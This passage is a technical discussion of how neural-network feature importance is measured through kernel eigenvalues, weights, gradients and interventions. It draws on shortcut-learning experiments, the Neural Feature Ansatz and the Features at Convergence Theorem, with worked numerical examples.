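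Real kernels are not constant, but they often have a large constant component. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) offers one reason. It shows that because ReLU activations are never negative, the average gradient over inputs lies along the dominant eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel. Lim and colleagues probably strengthened this effect at the start of training by initializing the last layer's weights at zero, which makes the initial kernel just the dot product of the activations entering that layer. In a ResNet-18 none of these activations is negative, so no entry of the initial kernel is negative either. The constant pattern's eigenvalue would have to be about 60–70% of |K| to explain the Waterbirds gaps completely. Lim and colleagues don't report this figure, so class imbalance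 is a plausible but unestablished explanation of the gaps.

The usual remedy is to centre the kernel by subtracting the average gradient from each example's gradient before taking dot products. A constant kernel then becomes zero. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) illustrates the problem with data at two points, one for each class, and the kernel x · x′ + 1. The classes are perfectly separable and the centred alignment is always 1, but the uncentred score is 0.71 when the classes are equally common and approaches 1 as either class comes to dominate. On one of the paper's real datasets, the accuracy of different kernels had a correlation of 0.95 with the centred score and −0.45 with the uncentred score.

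Lim and colleagues cite *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (Baratin, George and colleagues, 2020) for their score, but that paper used the centred version. It found that alignment with the true labels rises as networks train on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Telling whether centring would correct the failure on the altered Waterbirds would require the raw kernels. Centring should change the MNIST gaps little, because both labellings there have nearly equal numbers of +1s and −1s.

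### Pretraining can reverse the gap

Lim and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 models on Dogs vs Cats, one trained from scratch and one pretrained on ImageNet. In the training data, 95% of cats are dark and 95% of dogs are bright. The shortcut labels count dark cats as cats and everything else as dogs, so they differ from the true labels only for bright cats.

In the network trained from scratch, the kernel aligned more with the shortcut labels than with the true labels early and late in training, and the network depended on the shortcut. In the pretrained network, the kernel aligned more with the true labels throughout, and the predictions followed the true labels more closely. Lim and colleagues attribute the reversal to ImageNet's many pictures of dogs and cats, from which the network had already learned to tell the animals apart.

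This result contradicts the idea that shortcuts always have higher alignment, but it is some of the better evidence that alignment and reliance go together. Both reversed when the starting weights changed, although the training images were the same. Class imbalance can't explain the reversal, because dogs and cats are about equally common. But the result comes from only one dataset, and pretraining changes much more than the kernel's alignment.

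### Splitting the output into kernel features

Lim and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image each eigenvector responds to. They used a method from *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022), which treats each term in the converged output's sum over eigenvectors as a separate function. The gradient of that function's loss with respect to the pixels gives a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that affect the function most. In a small convolutional network, functions with large eigenvalues were mainly sensitive to the patch in Patched-MNIST and to the background in Waterbirds. In CelebA, they were more sensitive to the edges of the face or the background than to the hair. These maps don't show how much each function contributes to the final decision.

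Tsilivis and Kempe measured how well each function predicts labels on its own. They defined its usefulness as its accuracy on held-out images, and its robustness as its accuracy after an attack that shifts every pixel slightly to increase the loss. They examined the first 100 functions of the infinite-width kernels of several fully connected and convolutional networks, using MNIST and the cars and planes from CIFAR-10. Functions with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many others were useful but not robust, and their saliency maps looked random to human observers.

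For a linear kernel, this pattern follows from scale. An eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ and a mean square of 1 has the form v · x/√λ for a unit vector v, so moving an input a distance ε along v changes it by ε/√λ. Dividing the eigenvalue by 100 makes the eigenfunction ten times as sensitive to the same movement. A feature with a small eigenvalue can therefore have a large effect on the output when an attacker alters the pixels.

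Keeping only the most robust functions did not generally produce a good robust classifier. It gave some robustness for cars and planes, but on MNIST with all ten digits, Tsilivis and Kempe could not get good accuracy without losing robustness, because accurate classification required functions that were easy to attack. This result is in some tension with their remark that each eigenvalue weights a feature's importance in the final prediction, since the eigenvalue cancels from each function's values on the training images.

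### An experiment that would test scale directly

Lim and colleagues' patch-size experiment measured only alignment, which was almost certain to increase somewhat with patch size. If the patch's pixels have a value of 1, a 1 × 1 patch adds 1 to the dot product of any two patched images, and a 7 × 7 patch adds 49. Lim and colleagues also found that alignment rises when the shortcut agrees with the true label more often, so a high alignment score doesn't necessarily mean that the feature is large.

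*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a better way to measure reliance on a shortcut. The researchers put a coloured square in the corner of some of the dog images in CIFAR-10, trained a classifier, then put the same square on test images of ships. As they increased the share of dog images with the square, accuracy fell both on ships with the square and on dogs without it. They varied how common the square was but not its size.

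A direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers would keep the patch's agreement with the label at 95%, vary the patch's size, and train several networks to convergence for each combination of size and loss. For each network, they would record the kernel's centred alignment with the patch labels and with the true labels. They would then add the patch to held-out images, or remove it, and count how many decisions change. Replacing the digit while keeping the patch would give the same measure for the core feature. Hermann and colleagues measured reliance at several sizes with coloured shapes, so the new part would be measuring alignment in the same networks.

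The patch would also need some noise. In Patched-MNIST it is either fully present or absent, so a unit change can't be distinguished from signal scaling. Researchers could add a random amount to the brightness of each image's patch, then scale either the whole brightness (a unit change) or only the part that carries the label (signal scaling). The random amount should be the same for every pixel in a patch, because independent pixel noise would average out more in a larger patch and make that patch more informative.

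For a linear network trained on plenty of data with squared error, the theory predicts that a change of units will raise the patch's alignment without changing any decisions. If the same happened in a ResNet, alignment would be tracking the patch's size and not its influence. If more decisions changed as alignment rose, alignment would be a useful guide to how much ResNets rely on the patch, even though it fails in the linear case.

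## When do weights, kernels and interventions disagree about importance?

Much of the disagreement between weights, kernels and interventions comes from units. Recording a feature in smaller units raises its eigenvalue and lowers its weight, but reversing the feature still changes the output by the same amount. Some disagreement remains even when all features have the same scale. Correlated features share eigenfunctions, a large weight may serve only to cancel noise, and two networks that compute the same function can have different weights and different kernels. Interventions avoid most of these problems, though their results depend on what one changes.

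### How each measure responds to units

As shown earlier, multiplying one feature's values by c and retraining a linear model to convergence with squared error divides that feature's weight by c and leaves the function the same. The table shows what happens to the other measures when length in the earlier example, which contributes 0.6 to the output at ±4 cm, is converted to millimetres (c = 10).

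| Measure | Multiplied by | Length in centimetres | Length in millimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | c² | 16 | 1,600 |
| Covariance with the output | c | 2.4 | 24 |
| Weight | 1/c | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Squared input gradient | 1/c² | 0.0225 | 0.000225 |
| Squared weight × mean square | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Output change when flipped | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The input gradient is the rate at which the output changes with the feature's recorded value, which in a linear model is just the weight. The eigenvalue row assumes the fixed kernel x · x′ and a feature that is uncorrelated with the others. (The kernel of a trained deep linear network follows no single power of c, because one part of it grows with the feature's size and another part follows its weight.)

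The same problem arises in regression, where a raw coefficient gives the change in the outcome per recorded unit of a variable, so coefficients for length and for a test score aren't comparable. A standardized coefficient is the raw one multiplied by the variable's standard deviation and divided by the outcome's. For length this gives 0.15 × 4/1 = 0.6, the same as its contribution.

Standardizing removes the units but makes the coefficient depend on the population. If the same classifier were applied to objects whose lengths varied by only ±1 cm, the standardized coefficient for length would drop from 0.6 to 0.15, even though the function would be the same. The problem is more serious for rare features. A patch that appears in 1% of images and raises the output by 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its standardized coefficient is about 0.1 if the labels have a standard deviation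 of 1. In an image that has the patch, its effect is 1, ten times as large. A shortcut that is rare in training but common in use would therefore seem unimportant by this measure.

### Weights that cancel noise

A classifier can also put a large weight on a feature that carries no signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recordings. One channel measures a signal plus a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and another measures only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The best linear decoder, x₁ − x₂, recovers s exactly and gives both channels weights of the same size, although the second contains no signal.

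In another of their examples, the channel without signal has the larger weight. The two classes have means of +1.5 and −1.5 on the first channel and 0 on the second. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The optimal classifier is proportional to x₁ + 2x₂. Using the first channel alone misclassifies about 7% of examples, and adding the second reduces this to about 1%, because its noise tends to offset the noise in the first.

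Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into an activation pattern before interpreting them. For a model with one output, the pattern is each channel's covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance. In this example, the first channel has a total variance of 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27, so its covariance with the output is 3.27 − 2 × 0.30 = 2.67. The second channel's covariance is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0. The pattern is therefore nonzero only for the first channel, which is the only one that differs between the classes.

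But the classifier does use the second channel. Disconnecting it, so that it always read zero, would raise the error rate back to 7%. The activation pattern shows where the signal is in the data, which is what a neuroscientist or surgeon needs to know, but it can be zero for an input that the classifier relies on. For ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the label, so it depends only on the data and can't show how a classifier divides its weight among correlated inputs.

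### A dominant eigenfunction that mostly cancels out

The opposite mistake is to see influence where there is none. One example is the input x = (10z, y), where y is the label and z is a shortcut that agrees with it 90% of the time. This input keeps the two informative features from Puli and colleagues' data but omits the noise that let their cross-entropy model rely on the shortcut. The average of zy is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the second-moment matrix has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and 8 off it. Its eigenvalues are again about 100.64 and 0.36.

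The squared-error optimum is f(x) = y, so flipping z never changes the output. The top eigenvector is (0.997, 0.080), which points almost entirely along the shortcut. Projecting the output onto the two eigenfunctions splits it into

0.798z + 0.006y and −0.798z + 0.994y.

The two pieces add up to y. The mean square of the first piece is 0.080² × 100.64 ≈ 0.64, so the top eigenfunction accounts for about 64% of the output's mean square and the other accounts for 36%. The 64% doesn't measure the shortcut's effect on the output, even though the top eigenfunction is nearly equal to z. Flipping z from −1 to +1 raises the first piece by 1.6 and lowers the second by 1.6, so the output doesn't change.

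The 64% comes from the correlation between the features. The correlation between y and z is 0.8, and 0.8² = 0.64, so an output that depends only on y also correlates with z. The activation pattern has the same problem, since the output's covariance is 8 with the recorded shortcut and 1 with the core feature. A comparison of groups does too, since the average output is 0.8 for examples with z = +1 and −0.8 for those with z = −1, although the classifier ignores z.

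We could correctly identify an unused feature from its output share in the earlier deep linear example, but the features there were uncorrelated. When features are correlated, we have to add up the effects of changing z across all the eigenfunctions, which amounts to an intervention. The contribution is also correct here, at 0 for the shortcut and 1 for the core feature.

### One function, several kernels

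Even a complete description of the trained function doesn't determine its kernel. Take a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a · relu(wx), and a positive input x. The gradient is wx with respect to a and ax with respect to w, so for two positive inputs

K(x, x′) = (w² + a²)xx′.

The network a·relu(wx) computes relu(x) both when a = w = 1 and when a = 1/3 and w = 3, but its kernel at x = x′ = 1 is 2 in the first case and 9 + 1/9 ≈ 9.1 in the second. The next small training step would therefore change the second network's output at x = 1 about 4.6 times as much. Gradient flow keeps w² − a² constant, so the starting weights determine which version training reaches.

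Kernels and weights can rank features differently even when the network's function treats them identically. Suppose a network computes relu(x₁) + relu(x₂), with a separate hidden unit for each input. The first unit has first-layer weight w = 1 and output weight a = 1, and the second has w = 3 and a = 1/3. The function treats the two inputs identically, but the kernel is 2 at (1, 0) and about 9.1 at (0, 1). Ranking by first-layer weights would also put x₂ first, while ranking by output weights would put x₁ first.

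Weight decay reduces this ambiguity. Among all pairs with aw = 1, the sum a² + w² is smallest at a = w = 1, so a penalty on the squared weights pulls both networks towards these values. The result still depends on the units of the inputs.

### The Neural Feature Ansatz

For deep networks, there is a more systematic way to read feature use from the weights. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed what researchers now call the Neural Feature Ansatz. Let W be the first layer's weight matrix and let G be the average gradient outer product,

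G = average over the data of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. The ansatz is that after training

WᵀW is proportional to Gᵅ

for some power α > 0, often ½. Each diagonal entry of WᵀW is the sum of the squared weights leaving one input, and the matching entry of G is the output's mean squared gradient with respect to that input. If the ansatz holds, the inputs with the largest first-layer weights are also those to which the output is most sensitive. It also applies to deeper layers, with the layer's own inputs in place of x.

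Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the ansatz for linear networks of any depth L, with α = 1/L. They assume gradient flow and balanced starting weights, meaning that WₗWₗᵀ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ for neighbouring layers. In a linear network, G is the product W₁ᵀ…W_LᵀW_L…W₁. Balance lets us replace W_LᵀW_L with W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ, and repeating this for each layer gives G = (W₁ᵀW₁)ᴸ, so W₁ᵀW₁ = G^(1/L). If the starting weights are unbalanced, weight decay at rate ν shrinks the imbalance in proportion to exp(−2νt), so the ansatz holds in the long run.

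The proof doesn't use the labels. A balanced linear network satisfies the ansatz from its first step, before it has learned anything, so the ansatz alone doesn't show that the weights reflect useful features. In one experiment with five linear layers and unbalanced starting weights, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000.

The ansatz can also fail in a network that fits its target perfectly. Tansley and colleagues use the same function, relu(x₁) + relu(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over the four combinations of signs. A network with two hidden units and no biases can represent it only with one unit per input, so WᵀW is diagonal. But G isn't diagonal, because both partial derivatives equal 1 whenever both inputs are positive, and no positive power of G is diagonal either. Adding a third hidden unit with input weights (1, 1) and an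 output weight of zero makes the ansatz hold exactly, with α = 1, even though the unit doesn't affect the output.

### Why the weights line up with the gradients

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explain the ansatz through a kernel related to the NTK. Write h = Wx for the values that the first layer passes to its activation function. By the chain rule, ∇f = Wᵀ(∂f/∂h), so

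G = WᵀCW,

where C is the average of (∂f/∂h)(∂f/∂h)ᵀ. If C were a multiple of the identity matrix, G would be proportional to WᵀW and the ansatz would hold automatically. In trained networks C is usually far from the identity, so the ansatz requires the directions in which W is large to line up with those in which C is large.

In a network trained on a label built from products of five of its inputs, the correlation between WᵀW and G was 0.93. Replacing C with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors lowered the correlation to 0.53. The agreement therefore depends on the directions in C as well as on its eigenvalues.

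The matrix C belongs to what they call the pre-activation tangent kernel, the dot product of ∂f/∂h at two inputs. This is only part of the NTK. The first layer's share of the NTK is

[∂f(x)/∂h · ∂f(x′)/∂h] × (x · x′),

and the second factor, which the pre-activation kernel leaves out, is what makes the eigenvalue grow with the size of a feature. If we multiply a feature by c and divide its first-layer weights by c, then h, C and the pre-activation kernel all stay the same. The feature's diagonal entries in both WᵀW and G fall by a factor of c². Both sides of the ansatz therefore follow the squared weight, not the contribution.

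Gradient descent produces the alignment because each step changes W by a sum of terms of the form (∂f/∂h)xᵀ. Beaglehole and colleagues show that, early in training, the change in W produces nearly the same pattern in WᵀW as in G. The formulas for the two patterns differ only by one extra power of the pre-activation kernel, which has the same eigenvectors. Beaglehole and colleagues also prove perfect agreement at the start of training for very wide networks with inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere. All input directions have the same variance on a sphere, so the theorem doesn't cover features of different sizes.

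When features differ in size, the effect of scale on the weights reverses during training. This happens because the first layer of a linear network with very small starting weights follows the average of yx before it turns towards the final weights, as described earlier. The table shows the reversal for length and score, using the ratio of length's diagonal entry in WᵀW to score's.

| | Length in centimetres | Length in metres |
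|---|---|---|
| After the first steps | 64 | 0.0064 |
| After convergence | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| Ratio of squared contributions | 4 | 4 |

Changing from centimetres to metres reverses the ranking at both stages. Multiplying each diagonal entry of G by the feature's mean square gives a measure that doesn't depend on units. In a linear network, this is the feature's mean squared contribution.

Weight-based measures of importance also depend on the size of the starting weights. When Beaglehole and colleagues started from large weights, WᵀW stayed close to a multiple of the identity matrix after ordinary training, which would suggest that all inputs matter equally. These measures are therefore least informative in the lazy regime, where the theory of fixed kernels works best.

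### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an alternative to the ansatz directly from the conditions for convergence. Suppose that training adds a penalty of ν/2 times the sum of squared weights and reaches a point where the gradient of the total loss is zero. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to its input. Then

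WᵀW = −(1/(Nν)) Σᵢ gᵢxᵢᵀ.

The proof starts from the fact that, at convergence, νW plus the average of (∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ)xᵢᵀ equals zero, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ, substituting gᵢ for Wᵀ(∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ), and rearranging gives the theorem. The theorem applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and unlike the ansatz, it has no exponent to choose.

Each diagonal entry on the right-hand side is an average of gradient times input. Apart from the factor 1/ν, it measures how quickly the training loss would fall if we amplified the corresponding feature by a small percentage. The theorem therefore links a feature's first-layer weights to the error that the network could still remove by using the feature more.

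The theorem also shows why units matter under weight decay, as in the earlier ridge example. Multiplying a feature by c and dividing its weights by c leaves the function and gradient times input unchanged, but it divides the feature's entry in WᵀW by c². The two sides of the theorem's equation then no longer match, so training has to continue to a different function.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared the theorem with the ansatz in five-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error. The table gives the correlation of each prediction with the first layer's WᵀW after training.

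| Training data | Weight decay | Ansatz (α = ½) | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MNIST images | 10⁻⁴ | 0.899 | 0.890 |
| 2,000 MNIST images | 10⁻⁴ | 0.923 | 0.988 |
| 60,000 MNIST images | 10⁻⁴ | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 10⁻³ | 0.793 | 0.830 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 10⁻⁴ | 0.722 | 0.896 |

The theorem did better in every case except the smallest MNIST sample. It is exact at convergence, so the remaining gaps reflect training that stopped slightly early. The correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end, so the theorem is of little use for following how features develop. A correlation of 0.999 shows that the network has nearly converged, but not that WᵀW measures influence.

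They also constructed data on which the ansatz fails badly. The label is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 examples are the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the output has small gradients along x₁ and x₂ and none along x₃ and x₄, so G is concentrated on the first two inputs. The weights are concentrated on the last two because the larger coefficient requires larger weights. In a trained network with ten hidden units, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for the theorem's matrix and below 0.068 for G.

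Which inputs matter more here depends on how importance is measured. On ordinary data the output barely depends on x₃ and x₄, but setting both to 1 raises the output from 0.02 to 1.02. Setting only one of them to 1 has no effect.

In practice, the two matrices can be about equally useful. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used each in a kernel method that repeatedly reweights its inputs. Average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets was 85.2% with the theorem's matrix, 85.1% with G and 83.7% with no reweighting.

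### Small changes and large ones

Gradients describe very small changes, and larger changes can have quite different effects. Tansley and colleagues give a family of functions that includes

f(x) = 0.1 cos(100x₁) + x₂.

If x₁ is uniform between −π and π, the mean squared gradient is 50 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, but no change to x₁ can move the output by more than 0.2. Multiplying by the feature's mean square doesn't fix this, because the gradient is large only over tiny distances.

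A function can also depend completely on a feature while having almost no gradient with respect to it. If the output is tanh(5z) and z is always +1 or −1, the gradient at either value is about 0.0009, but flipping z changes the output by about 2. A confident classifier's output often behaves like this after a sigmoid or softmax turns it into a probability, so it is usually better to measure gradients before that step.

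### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will the network learn a pattern? | Kernel eigenvalue | The kernel may change during training |
| How much does a feature move the output on ordinary data? | Contribution, or random replacement | Understates rare features |
| Which inputs carry information about the label? | Correlation with the output | Includes features that the classifier ignores |
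| How sensitive is the output to tiny changes? | Input gradient | Depends on units and misses large changes |
| What happens if the feature changes? | Intervention | Depends on the replacement value |

The eigenvalue should depend on units when it is used to measure learning speed, because units affect how fast gradient descent learns. To predict how much the network will learn about a particular task, we also need the labels' projection onto each eigenfunction.

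Random replacement extends the contribution to nonlinear networks. It replaces the feature's value in each example with the value from another randomly chosen example, keeps everything else the same, and measures the change in the output. In a linear network, if the feature has mean zero, half the mean squared change equals the squared contribution. Flipping length changes the output by 1.2, and a random replacement flips it half the time, so the mean squared change is 0.72. Half of that is 0.36, the square of length's contribution of 0.6. The result doesn't depend on the feature's units, and it is zero for a shortcut that the classifier ignores, however strongly the shortcut correlates with the label.

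### Running an intervention

The first step is to decide what counts as the feature. In the heartbeat example, changing the second channel alone changes the decoder's output, but changing the heartbeat itself affects both channels equally and leaves the output the same. If the question is about a property of the world, such as the background of a photograph, the intervention should change every part of the input that the property affects.

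The size of the change to a feature should come from the data. Adding 1 to the recorded length changes the output by 0.15 if the length is in centimetres and by 15 if it is in metres, so the result again depends on the units. Replacing the feature's value with one from another example avoids this. In images, this can mean pasting the background of one photograph behind the bird from another.

Removing a feature and reversing it can give different answers about its importance. In the earlier example of redundant features, x = y(3, 1), the larger feature contributes 0.9 to the output and the smaller one 0.1. Setting the larger feature to zero reduces the output for a positive example from 1 to 0.1, which leaves the decision unchanged. Reversing it reduces the output to −0.8, which changes the decision. Removal is the right test if the feature will be missing when the classifier is in use, and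 reversal if it will point to the wrong class.

Retraining the network without the feature is also useful, but it shows whether the task requires the feature, while an intervention shows whether a particular trained network uses it. Because these features are redundant, a network retrained without the larger one would still classify every example correctly by using the smaller one.

Changing one feature at a time can miss interactions, as with x₃ and x₄ above. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* addresses this for two features by probing the model on a grid of many combinations of their values. With more features, researchers can jointly change the pairs most likely to interact.

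Edited images may also look unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be reacting to the edit itself rather than to the shortcut. A control edit helps separate the two effects. For example, to test a patch in one corner, one could add a patch of the same size and brightness where a patch never predicted the label. If both edits change the same number of decisions, the result is only weak evidence that the network uses the shortcut.

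Researchers should record both the change in the output and the share of decisions that flip, because a feature can move every output without reversing any decision. They should do this separately for examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and examples where it disagrees, and make the same kind of change to the core feature for comparison. If 5% of decisions flip in a test of 1,000 images, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. That figure includes only the variation from the choice of images, so researchers need several training runs to measure how much the result varies between networks.
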